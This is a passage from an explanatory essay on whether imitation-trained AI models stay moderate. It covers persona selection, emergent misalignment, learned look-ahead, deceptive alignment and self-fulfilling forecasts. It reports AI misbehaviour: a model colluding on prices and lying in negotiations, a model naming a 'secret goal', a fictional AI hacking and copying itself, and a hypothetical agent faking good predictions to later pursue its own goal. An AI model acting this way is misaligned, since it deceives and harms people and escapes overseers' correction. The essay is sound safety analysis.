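Developers could approximate the method by training several networks and asking a person for help when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which a similar rule made an imitator more robust. The formal guarantee would not apply to this approximation, because all the networks could make the same mistake. A later reinforcement learning proposal by Cohen and colleagues builds on the imitator that asks for help.

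### From ideal imitators to real ones

Ordinary language models don't ask for help in this way; they produce an output even in situations unlike anything in their data. Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator will imitate people well. Good performance on ordinary text supports this assumption for ordinary situations, which don't include a possible takeover.

In some situations, it is unclear what good imitation would mean. No text describes the actual experience of a person who thinks a hundred times faster than everyone else and can make copies of themselves. An imitator in that position might act like an office worker who hasn't noticed anything unusual, or like a person who has just discovered a huge advantage over everyone else. Both are plausible extrapolations from human data, but their risks are very different.

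Running many copies would also make it harder to ask for help. If a million imitators each made one decision per second and asked for help once in every 10,000 decisions, they would send people 100 questions per second. The people answering would have little time to understand each situation, so their answers could be worse than those the demonstrators would have given if they had been acting all along.

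The safety of a large group of imitators depends partly on whom they imitate. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would use a sudden advantage to seize power. With imitators of 1,000 different people, the chance of including at least one such person is about 10%, but the other 999 might resist. With 1,000 imitators of the same person, the chance is only 0.01%, but if that person would seize power, all the imitators might be willing to do so and could cooperate. Human dictators need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, whereas copies of a dictator could do those jobs themselves.

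A defender of imitation could argue that people usually gain power slowly and often care less about getting more once they are comfortable. An imitator that suddenly tried to control everything would be acting unlike most people, and many imitators working for different owners would limit one another. This makes a takeover by a typical imitator less likely, but it offers less protection if developers choose to imitate unusually ambitious people for their higher productivity.

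People could also misuse imitators that work perfectly. A government might run millions of copies of obedient and competent officials, then use them to remove the officials who would have refused its orders. The copies could all behave just as the people they imitated would. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't address this kind of misuse, because it concerns an imitator that takes control on its own initiative.

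### Harms other than extinction after a takeover

The argument covers only extinction that follows total control over humanity. Someone who released an engineered pathogen could kill a very large number of people without controlling anyone. The claim that no human has controlled humanity is irrelevant to that danger, although the claim that very few people want extinction still helps. Only the claim about control applies to permanent rule by an AI that kept people alive.

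Lesser harms are common in human behavior. People commit fraud, blackmail one another and start wars, and an accurate imitator of the whole population would sometimes do the same. Imitating carefully chosen people would reduce these harms, but only if the data and the prompt reliably select those people.

Cohen and Hutter advise regulators to treat imitation learners differently from long-term planning agents, whose spread they think governments will need to restrict. They worry that burdensome rules for safer algorithms could delay those restrictions. Their argument supports lighter rules on extinction risk for imitators, but regulators would still need rules on fraud and other crimes that an imitator could learn from people.

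## Prompts and training that make a model play a goal-maximizing character

Base models learn from text by millions of writers, including the words of villains and machines those writers invented. A network that matches this text perfectly can continue in the voice of any of these writers or characters, so a prompt can produce immoderate behavior without any flaw in the imitation. Fine-tuning can do the same, sometimes unintentionally.

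### How a base model settles on a character

According to the simulator view, a base model is a general rule for continuing text, not any of the people it imitates. A character appears when someone applies the rule to a particular opening. The laws of physics are a common comparison, since they govern a burglar and the police officer chasing him equally. Similarly, a network that writes a schemer's lines will just as readily write the lines of whoever stops the scheme. *Using predictors in corrigible systems* makes the same distinction. It accepts that a predictor's output can include an agent pursuing a goal, but not that the model shares the agent's values. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) similarly claims only that language models can simulate goal-directed behavior in some contexts, not that they are human-like in general.

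*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completed a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. David writes a lukewarm reference that hurts her chances. Continuing such a story well requires some representation of what each character wants and knows.

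On this view, a base model is only as moderate as the character it is continuing. Let P(c) be the share of text by characters of type c, and let x be the text so far. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the writer is of type c:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / Σ P(x | c′) P(c′)

An ideal predictor then averages over the possible writers, where π_c is the behavior of type c:

π(a | x) = Σ P(c | x) π_c(a | x)

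Suppose one writer in 1,000 is ruthless and would commit fraud half the time in some business situation, while the others would do so one time in 1,000. Suppose also that ruthless writers are 20 times as likely as the others to say "whatever it takes", and 50 times as likely to add "nobody can find out".

| Text so far | Chance that the writer is ruthless | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening | 0.1% | 0.15% |
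| With the first phrase | 2% | 1.1% |
| With both phrases | 50% | 25% |

Averaged over all the contexts in its data, the model still commits fraud as rarely as people do. But users don't choose prompts in proportion to how often they occur in the data. The two phrases together make the ruthless writer 1,000 times as likely relative to the others, which is about 10 bits of evidence. A user can get that much selection by typing a sentence, while a quantilizer would have to pick the best of about 1,000 samples.

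The model's own output also becomes part of the context. If it writes about committing fraud after the neutral opening, the chance that the writer is ruthless rises from 0.1% to 33%, and the rest of the text will reflect this. This inference is correct for a human writer, but it can mislead a model that is choosing its own actions. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a similar problem called auto-suggestive delusion, which Ortega and colleagues discussed in 2021. Suppose medical records list prescriptions but not what the doctors saw. A model trained to predict these records correctly learns that a strong drug suggests a serious illness. If the same model writes prescriptions, it may pick a strong drug by chance and then continue as if someone had found a serious illness. An agent could likewise take a drastic step by chance and then continue as if there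 had been a good reason for it.

### Asking for success

Asking a model to succeed can also change the character it plays, even though most users want good results and not a ruthless character. The request can take several forms.

The simplest way to change which character a model plays is to describe a different one, such as an expert, in the prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* includes a test of this on a version of GPT-3.5 with some post-training. When the prompt was the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution. When the title also labeled the document a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The second document was more confident, but not necessarily better. According to *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, a model that can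 predict what a capable expert would do is usually less capable than that expert when used as an agent.

Users can also directly ask a model to pursue a goal relentlessly. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximize profits. It colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to reduce costs. Real businesspeople do both, so the model may have been imitating an unscrupulous one. However, it had also been through extensive post-training, so the example doesn't show how a base model would respond.

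Developers can instead build success into the training data. *predictive model agents are sort of corrigible* explains the basic idea behind the Decision Transformer, a model of this type:

1. Collect records of agents at work, with the situation, action and reward at each step.
2. Put the total reward at the beginning of each record.
3. Train a network to predict the records.
4. To use the network, write the desired total at the beginning and let it predict the actions.

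The training objective is still prediction, and the reward is just part of the context. For a situation s and a desired total R, the ideal model chooses actions with these probabilities:

π(a | s, R) = p(a | s) p(R | s, a) / p(R | s)

When the user asks for a total reward R, the model picks each action with probability proportional to how common the action is in the data times how often it led to R. If the user instead asks for any total in the top fraction q, and results depend only on the actions, the model is a quantilizer that ranks whole records by reward, so no record becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the data.

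Ordinary text contains scores too, such as upvotes, sales figures and grades. In a forum comment, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that rewards in text don't have to be numbers labeled as rewards. A base model may therefore learn to associate some kinds of writing with success even if no developer added labels. Another comment on the same post argues that training on recorded data makes a model less goal-directed than reinforcing its own best samples does, because prediction has to cover all the possibilities. Training on recorded data still makes the model somewhat goal-directed, since predicting a goal-directed writer requires simulating one.

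### Scores higher than any in the data

A model trained this way can sometimes do better than every record in its data. Suppose a delivery route has two legs, each of which takes three minutes by the main road or five by a side road. No driver in the data used the main road for both legs, so the fastest trip took eight minutes. If the model learns to associate less remaining time with the main road on each leg, it can respond to a request for a six-minute trip by using the main road for both, which is still an ordinary way to drive. This works because the score is a sum of parts that all occur in the data.

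Asking a model for a high score can backfire when success depends on luck. Suppose that 900 people worked for a day and earned $50 each, while 100 people entered a free lottery with a 1% chance of winning $1,000, and one of them won. The only person who got $1,000 entered the lottery, so a model trained on these records and asked for $1,000 will always enter it too. It will earn $10 on average, instead of the $50 it would have earned by working. The term p(R | s, a) favors whatever action most often led to exactly the requested result, even if that action usually turns out badly. This is a serious problem for moderation because, if people who took wild risks are overrepresented among the most successful, asking a model for extraordinary success makes it more likely to take wild risks.

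Missing information causes another kind of failure. *On Goal-Models* notes that decision transformers do not model causality and are easily misled when the data omit something that influenced the agents. For example, an investor with a secret tip might buy a stock just before it rises. A model that imitates successful investors would learn to make bold purchases without having the tip.

If no record has the requested score and there is no trend to extend, p(R | s) is zero and the formula gives no answer. The model's behavior then depends on how the network happens to generalize. It might produce its best ordinary work, or it might continue as if the record were fiction, a data error or the work of a cheater.

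### When an AI is the most likely author

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, studies how to use a powerful predictor safely. It treats the model as predicting the output of a "camera", meaning the whole process that turns events in the world into training data. A prompt works like an observation, and the model infers the events that would best explain it. The paper's main proposal is to have the model predict people doing difficult work, such as AI alignment research, in a world without powerful AI.

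The proposal becomes harder to carry out as the requested work gets better. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional people in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. Similarly, a prompt for brilliant research could lead a model to predict the research of an AI, and that AI might be a schemer with its own goals. This could happen even if the model's data contained no examples of such an AI, as long as the model gave some probability to one existing. The model could be dangerous without being superintelligent, because even a person doing their best to act like a malicious superintelligence would be a dangerous adviser.

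Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 10,000 probability that a deceptive superintelligence already exists and would fake the requested document. If people had a 1% chance of producing the document themselves, the chance that the AI wrote it is about 1%, but if they had a one-in-a-million chance, it rises to about 99%. Requests for less likely achievements are therefore more dangerous, and no description of the future can reduce the probability that such an AI already exists.

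*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes many possible remedies. The prompt could describe a world where a disaster had destroyed chip factories, or where alignment researchers had survived a nuclear war, but the model might assign those events a lower probability than deception by an AI. Developers could train only on older data, but that would make the model less useful. They could also remove AI-generated text from the training data, but it would be hard to remove all of it. Users could divide a project into many small requests, but they could not safely feed each answer into the next prompt, because a year's worth of research appearing overnight is even less plausible than the same research appearing over a year. If each separate request has an independent probability p of eliciting a malicious AI's answer, users should expect to get one after about 1/p requests.

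The simplest remedy is for users to make less ambitious requests. They can raise the ambition gradually and stop when the answers no longer improve, because going further adds risk without adding ability. The aim is to stay within the paper's limit of what people could conceivably do, since asking for more can lose the benefits of human data.

### A model that takes itself for a fictional AI

Branwen's 2022 short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* imagines a model that changes character without being asked to. An AI called HQU trains on a huge range of tasks, including predicting text and earning rewards. It reads a dialogue about Clippy, an evil AI that wants to make paperclips, and notices that Clippy's circumstances match its own. It assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. It then calculates that Clippy could take control of its own reward and collect far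 more than HQU ever has.

The calculation shifts HQU's choices slightly toward what Clippy would do, such as learning to hack. HQU treats these choices as further evidence that it is Clippy, and the probability rises to 0.1%. Eventually it breaks into a website and copies itself there. A safe AI would not have done this, so HQU becomes certain that it is Clippy.

HQU treats its own actions as evidence, which is the same feedback as in the fraud example. But a pure imitator that gave the Clippy explanation a probability of 0.001% would act on it about once in 100,000 times. In the story, the small probability matters because HQU multiplies it by an enormous reward. The story is therefore a better warning about combining prediction with reward than about prediction alone.

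Cohen and Hutter discuss a version of the scenario with only an imitator. They note that Branwen considers the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely. In this version, the imitator comes to believe that its recent actions are part of a superintelligence's origin story, and it takes over the world because that is how it expects the story to continue. They first reply that the imitator has little reason to believe this, because ordinary people actually produced its data. Someone would have to set up the story deliberately, as the makers of ChaosGPT did.

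Their second reply applies even if someone does. The imitator would be continuing a story by a human author, and no human author knows how to take over the world. An author can write a story in which an AI seizes every government's computers, but connecting the author's keyboard to the internet would not make that happen in reality.

The reply is sound for an ideal imitator of one author, which would reproduce that author's ignorance just as Maia reproduces weak players' blunders. A large language model, however, has learned from programmers, chemists and security researchers as well as novelists, and it can combine their knowledge in one story. When a character types a command, many human authors would write something that only looks technical. But a model may write a command that works, either because the context suggests an expert author or because post-training has favored working code.

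An agent also doesn't need a complete plan. If its text goes to a real computer, the computer's output becomes part of the context, and a model continuing as a competent hacker would correct failed commands by trial and error, as human hackers do. This doesn't give the model a method of world takeover that no human could devise, so Cohen and Hutter's reply remains strong against the specific concern they address. It does much less to rule out crimes that skilled people already know how to commit. Their reply also assumes a human author, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* predicts that this assumption will fail when users ask for superhuman work.

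### Narrow fine-tuning that changes the character

Unlike a prompt, which changes the character for one conversation, fine-tuning can change it in all of them. Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned several models on conversations in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

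This was supervised training on examples, with no reward to pursue. Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of character would write such code. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that the assistant could be careful, careless or malicious, and that each training example is independent evidence about which:

| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
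| Probability before fine-tuning | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of writing flawed code | 1% | 30% | 90% |
| Probability after one example | 71.7% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
| Probability after five examples | Almost 0 | 4% | 96% |

Carelessness is initially ten times as likely as malice, but a careless person would sometimes write secure code by luck, so consistently flawed code is evidence of malice. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant would also write it, so the examples provide little evidence about character. This would explain why the teaching examples were harmless. Developers can prevent the effect in the same way, by changing the training prompts to request the unwanted behavior, which is called inoculation prompting.

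Other experiments support the explanation. Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. Strengthening it made the models behave worse, and suppressing it made them behave better. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its original training data, so fine-tuning had apparently strengthened something the network already represented. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns for traits such as evil and sycophancy, which both prompts and training could strengthen. The effect also extends beyond bad behavior. A model fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

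The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different account, that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. The two accounts are compatible if safety training mainly works by making a well-behaved character more likely. But erosion alone doesn't explain the bird result, and the harmless results with secure code show that the content of the examples matters.

The finding is worrying for moderation mainly because the change was so broad. A developer who fine-tunes a model on aggressive sales calls might get an assistant that is ruthless in other tasks too. But a toxic answer in a chat is very different from the sustained pursuit of a goal. Some of these models wrote that they wanted to take over the world, but villains in fiction say the same thing, and writing it requires no planning. Researchers have since found broad misalignment in models that learned to cheat for reward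 in reinforcement learning.

### Persona selection and its critics

Marks and colleagues think these results support their view that post-training mainly refines one of the network's many characters, the Assistant. If they are right, developers can predict an AI's behavior largely by asking what kind of person or fictional AI would have been trained that way.

The characters a model can play include fictional AIs as well as people. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", it continued with "making paperclips". Its post-training probably didn't reward that goal, but the goal is familiar from writing about dangerous AI. Positive examples might help. One study found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the training data improved the assistants trained on it.

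Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and compare several possibilities. At one extreme, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. In between, post-training might teach the network a simple mechanism for switching characters. If developers trained a model to keep users engaged, for example, the mechanism could learn to switch to whichever character held the user's attention. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters wanted it. This matters for the argument for moderation because the mechanism could choose characters in an immoderate way even if every character was moderate.

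One experiment counts against the purest simulator view. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete an unfinished user message in which the user flips a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model wrote that the coin landed on the side for the harmless problem 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The base model gave the two sides roughly equal probabilities across many versions of the test, so post-training had affected predictions about events outside the Assistant's control. The Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

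*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that persona selection is roughly true today but argues that it will fail for superintelligent AI. In the essay's example, a robot wants to make coffee, but a baby is in its way. A friendly character won't think of kicking the baby, or will reject the idea after considering the result. Reinforcement learning makes a model better at proposing plans and choosing between them, but it does so by rewarding success at tasks such as programming and mathematics, which is very different from how people develop their values. Since the training data contains no real superintelligence, the character would also have to extend its values to situations that no human has faced, and the essay argues that the result would probably differ from what people would have chosen for themselves.

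One commenter on the essay points out that people who greatly increased their own intelligence would also have no example to follow, so the problem isn't specific to language models. Another expects the motivations that post-training strengthens to persist as models improve, rather than suddenly give way to those of an imagined superintelligent character. The same commenter sees a different danger in a character that resents its work but hides its resentment until it has enough power to stop obeying. Such a character would look moderate in every test that developers could safely run.

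## Learned search inside models trained to predict

A network that imitates a moderate character might still contain a process that is not moderate. People plan, so a network that predicts them well may learn to plan too, and some researchers fear that the planning process would pursue goals of its own. This could happen only if networks learn to search through possible futures when trained to predict, and the search selects outputs for their effects on the world. A network could search through possible futures without trying to bring any of them about, as a weather service simulates storms without trying to cause them.

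### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that a network trained on human text faces harder problems than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two primes. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a network that predicts them from the product has to factor it, which is much harder when the numbers are large. If the primes have 100 digits each, a network that can only guess the first one has a loss of about 225 nats on that line, while one that could factor would have almost none.

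Less artificial text raises the same problem. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, which the researchers may not have been able to predict. An essay may have taken days to write, but the network has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps. It also has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make, though that person makes them without trying. Yudkowsky compares the network to an actress who portrays someone's errors accurately without being as prone to error herself. He concludes that the task can require more than human intelligence, and that it would be surprising if networks trained on a task so different from those humans face ended up thinking as people do.

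In a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Christiano agreed that a predictor could become much smarter than people in the limit. But he thought the loss function left open the important question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people say or by predicting what people say. One could ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then ask it to predict a person reasoning about it step by step. If the second method gives better answers, the model owes part of its ability to copying human reasoning. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before models reached the limit where copying no longer helps.

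He also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction reveals much about real networks. A program that sees its opponent's rock paper scissors move in encrypted form must break the encryption to play perfectly, but it can win a third of its games without learning anything impressive. Similarly, a network can fail on every list of large primes and still have a low average loss.

Another critic pointed out that people also face a prediction task with no upper limit, because brains predict what the senses will report. A later essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes the same comparison. The critic added that a network has limited computing power and will use it where it reduces the loss most. The way to predict someone's systematic errors that takes the least computation may be to reproduce the process that causes them, and random errors are not worth trying to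 predict. On this view, a predictor with limited computing power could end up thinking in fairly human ways.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that a predictor need not stop improving once it reaches human level. It is a weaker objection to the claim that imitating human text leads to moderate behavior, because the correct answer in training is still whatever the person wrote, even if the model is more capable than that person. The remaining danger is that the learned process behind accurate predictions might apply its abilities to something other than prediction.

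### Look-ahead in a chess network

The most detailed evidence that a network can learn to look ahead comes from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024) studied the network that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela. Leela normally combines this network with a separate search program, but they used the network alone, so it had to choose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. It still reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

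The network's developers trained it to imitate the results of searches guided by an earlier Leela network, rather than human play. The earlier network came from a line of programs that improve by playing against themselves, so reinforcement learning shaped the player that this network imitated.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. The researchers tested this in three ways:

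- **Replacing internal activity.** They changed each puzzle slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on the changed version, and copied its activity for one square into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square was much smaller.
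- **Cutting a connection.** One component often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Deleting that single connection had a large effect in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to below 18%. Deleting the component's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.
- **Reading out the future move.** A simple program trained on the network's activity could identify where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. The same method managed 15% on a network with random parameters.

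These tests followed one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The depth of this look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

A network can have a working search and still not follow it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move the same Leela network would have played after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network had the winning move partway through but chose another at the end. Its look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the late layers favored safe play, and the winning move often involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity to make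 it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

This is slight evidence that habits learned from data can restrain a search. But "safe" here means protecting one's own king, and the restraint was a mistake even by the training objective. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that would have supplied the training target, and it put 93% of its weight on the winning move. More training on such positions would therefore push the network to follow its internal search.

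### Planning ahead in language models

Chess may favor look-ahead more than most tasks do, and Leela learned from a player that searches. Rhyme is a convenient test of look-ahead in language models because a poet often has to choose the last word of a line before writing the rest.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had been trained to predict the next token and then post-trained. The researchers gave it a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Patterns of activity for "rabbit" and "habit" appeared at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" pattern also helped produce the earlier word "like", which set up a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers inserted patterns for other words at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted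 word 70% of the time, usually building a sensible line around it. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) found much less planning in open models. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, all of which had some post-training. They counted something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word caused the model both to write that word later and to write a suitable lead-up to it.

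In the easiest task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always chose "a" in tasks like this, while the largest correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely, so the model was using the later word to choose the earlier one.

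Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance, and in this task the models mostly met only the first condition. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models usually began the second line with little planning and retrieved the rhyme from the earlier text near the end of the line.

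Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared three families of open models, all first trained to predict the next token. They could read information about the coming rhyme from the larger models' activity at the line break. But replacing that activity changed the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, where it worked up to 63% of the time. The others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, kept using the last word of the first line. A model can therefore contain information about a future word without using it, so being able to read out that word is weak evidence of planning.

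Next-token training can teach a network to prepare for later words. What the network computes at a line break in a poem remains available for later predictions, so training can reward it for storing something useful there. But training does not reward it for writing a word that would make later words easier to predict, because the text is already fixed. A network that chooses "like" in preparation for "rabbit" is predicting what a poet who planned the line would write, rather than choosing words to make its own later predictions easier.

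### Where next-token training fails to teach planning

The path-finding experiments by Bachmann and Nagarajan are the strongest evidence that prediction does not always teach search. Their networks learned only by next-token prediction and failed at the one step that required finding which path led to the goal. With d paths to choose from, they were right about one time in d, no better than guessing, even after training on 200,000 examples that they could reproduce perfectly.

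The task is easy to solve by starting at the goal and tracing the only path back. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks to write the route in reverse, even small ones learned it. In the normal order, once a network has learned to copy each later step from the map, only the first step still trains it to work out the whole route.

They argue that this makes the solution extremely hard to find. Suppose that tracing the route takes five operations in the right order, and that the network could try ten candidates for each. Only one of 100,000 combinations gives the right first step, and a nearly correct combination does no better than any other wrong one. When the network has to predict the whole route at once, it can learn the last steps first and work backward from them.

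Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the same shortcut may explain why language models plan so little. If a model fails to plan for "an", its training text supplies the word anyway, and the model can continue from there. Models that learn from their own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, must continue from whatever their poor planning produced, so they may face more pressure to plan. Sandmann and colleagues cite work that found planning in a network trained by reinforcement learning to play the puzzle game Sokoban.

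So imitation can teach a model to look ahead, most clearly when the player it imitates looks ahead, but it doesn't always. The language models in these studies are smaller or older than the leading models of late 2026, which probably plan more, since planning increased with size among the Qwen models.

### A subroutine that directs attention

There is more argument than experiment on whether search would lead a model to pursue outcomes. Cohen and Hutter reject six arguments, three of which concern a goal-directed subroutine inside an imitator.

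In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky argued that the part of a network that directs its attention would try to take control of humanity in order to predict more accurately.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that gaining control over humanity helps mainly with long-term goals, whereas predicting the next action is a very short-term one. Their main reply concerns what the subroutine would believe about its own choices. It could use either of two models:

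- In the simple model, its choices affect only the current computation, which ends with a prediction and a score.
- In the larger model, its choices change the state of a computer on Earth, and through that computer they can affect everything else.

Both models fit everything the subroutine has observed, because its choices have never visibly affected the outside world before a prediction was finished. The larger model needs an extra part to describe such effects, so a learner that prefers simple explanations should choose the smaller one. A hardware fault might let some computations affect the world directly, but engineers build computers to prevent this. A subroutine whose model left out such effects would have no reason to look for them.

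Cohen and Hutter argue that the larger model would require something extra even if the network must already understand the Earth, including the computer it runs on, to predict people. Their reason is that this knowledge covers only what the computer actually does. To choose between actions, the subroutine also has to know what would happen if it did something else, so it must connect each option to a particular physical change in the computer.

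That connection may be simpler than they suppose. Modern training data includes detailed descriptions of how AI systems work, and a network that can predict those descriptions already has most of the information it needs to make the connection. However, treating the larger model as true would not improve the network's predictions of text that already exists. Training therefore doesn't favor using that model to choose what to compute, even if the network could describe it in an essay.

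### From computing a plan to carrying it out

Yudkowsky argued in 2023, in a related vein, that if a network can simulate people working out how to achieve their ends, some part of it must be able to work out such things itself. That part, he argued, might work out that controlling people is the best way to achieve its own ends, and act on it.

Cohen and Hutter object that this conflates two kinds of planning. Human planning is fairly good but a bit lazy, while ideal planning would use every available resource. A network needs to simulate human planning to predict people, but it is unclear why simulating ideal planning would help.

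They also point out that computing a plan doesn't carry it out. A planning subroutine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. Suppose the network is predicting someone who wants to manufacture computers and can send emails and use a bank account. The subroutine works out which emails to send, but at that point the plan is only numbers in the computer's memory, and the network hasn't sent any emails.

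The computation alone would be dangerous only if the subroutine planned with a different list of actions, each of which was to write certain values into the neural network's memory. Finishing the plan would then also carry it out. But people don't act by writing values into a neural network's memory, so simulating their planning never requires such a list.

An ordinary plan therefore has to pass through several steps before it affects anything:

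1. The subroutine computes what the simulated person would plan.
2. The rest of the network uses the plan to predict what that person would write or do next.
3. The software samples an output from the prediction.
4. Someone reads the output and acts on it, or a program carries it out.

When developers connect a model to email and a bank account, they turn its text into real actions, but the plan is still the one the simulated person would have made. This supports Cohen and Hutter's reply to the fear of a subroutine that acts for its own ends. It offers no protection if the simulated person is a fraudster, or if the network has learned to plan more thoroughly than the person it is simulating.

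The look-ahead inside the chess network Leela doesn't move any pieces, and the network's late layers sometimes override what it finds. But when a program plays the network's moves, it usually wins, because the network learned to match a player that was trying to win. A model that imitates someone determined to achieve an outcome will often behave as they would, even if it has no goal beyond imitation.

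### A hidden agent that predicts well for now

Cohen and Hutter adapt the third argument, deceptive alignment, from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. It supposes that the network contains an agent that already has its own goal. The agent believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will change it if it predicts badly, and that its outputs will affect the world after training. It therefore predicts well during training to preserve its goal, and acts on the goal later. Its training record would look the same as an honest predictor's.

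Cohen and Hutter note that the paper's examples concern reinforcement learning and that it claims only that such deception might happen. They give two reasons to doubt it would happen in an imitator.

The first is that training gives the agent no reason to hold those beliefs. To help with prediction, the agent only needs to understand the current computation. It doesn't need to believe that anything will exist after the next update to the network's parameters, or that the updated network will still be "it". People take this continuity for granted because their survival depends on it, but a subroutine can do its job without any idea of what it is.

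Second, predicting well would not protect the agent. To predict people, the network must contain a part that computes what a person would do, and during training the agent only approves that part's answer. A fixed instruction to use the answer would work equally well, so the agent's parameters would be more useful doing something else, such as spotting exceptions. Training keeps adjusting all the parameters that affect the output, and an agent whose only safe choice is to approve cannot control those adjustments.

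The agent and the imitator might share parameters, which would make it harder to remove one without damaging the other. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to recognize both images and music, then trains only on images. The network gradually loses its ability to recognize music, even though the same parameters served both tasks. They admit that the argument depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive.

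The second reason has a gap. The usual training updates change parameters only if they affect the loss, so they would not change an agent that stayed completely inactive until it saw clear signs that training was over. (Many developers also shrink all parameters slightly at each step, which would slowly erode such an agent.) But training to predict would not reward the network for building this agent in the first place. The reply therefore gives better grounds for thinking that a deceptive agent would be unlikely to develop than for being sure that training would remove one.

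### Predictions that change what they predict

The replies above assume that the right answer is fixed before the network makes its prediction. That holds for text that already exists, but may not hold when people read a prediction and react to it.

Suppose that a widely trusted system publishes the chance that a bank will fail this year. If it publishes a figure below 50%, customers stay calm and the bank has a 30% chance of failing. If it publishes a higher figure, they withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. Forecasts of 30% and 99% are then both correct once published. But their average losses differ:

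| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.61 nats |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 nats |

The forecast that destroys the bank gets the better score because it makes the future easier to predict. A system that chose forecasts for their accuracy would choose this one, even if it had no goals involving banks or money.

Whether training encourages this depends on how it assigns credit. Ordinary next-token prediction raises the probability of the words in a finished document. The update treats those words as fixed, so the network gets no credit for having influenced them. The same is true of any news reports about the bank that developers later add to the training data. The system might still keep predicting 99% if an early mistake caused a panic and later training data recorded the failures. But that would be an accident of feedback, and the system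 would be just as likely to stay at 30% if it had started there.

In reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward, by contrast, the system tries various forecasts, people react, and training strengthens whichever forecasts scored best after publication. The system would learn to publish 99% because of the effect this has. Developers could produce a similar result without reinforcement learning by running many forecasters and keeping the ones with the best records, since some may have good records because they influenced events.

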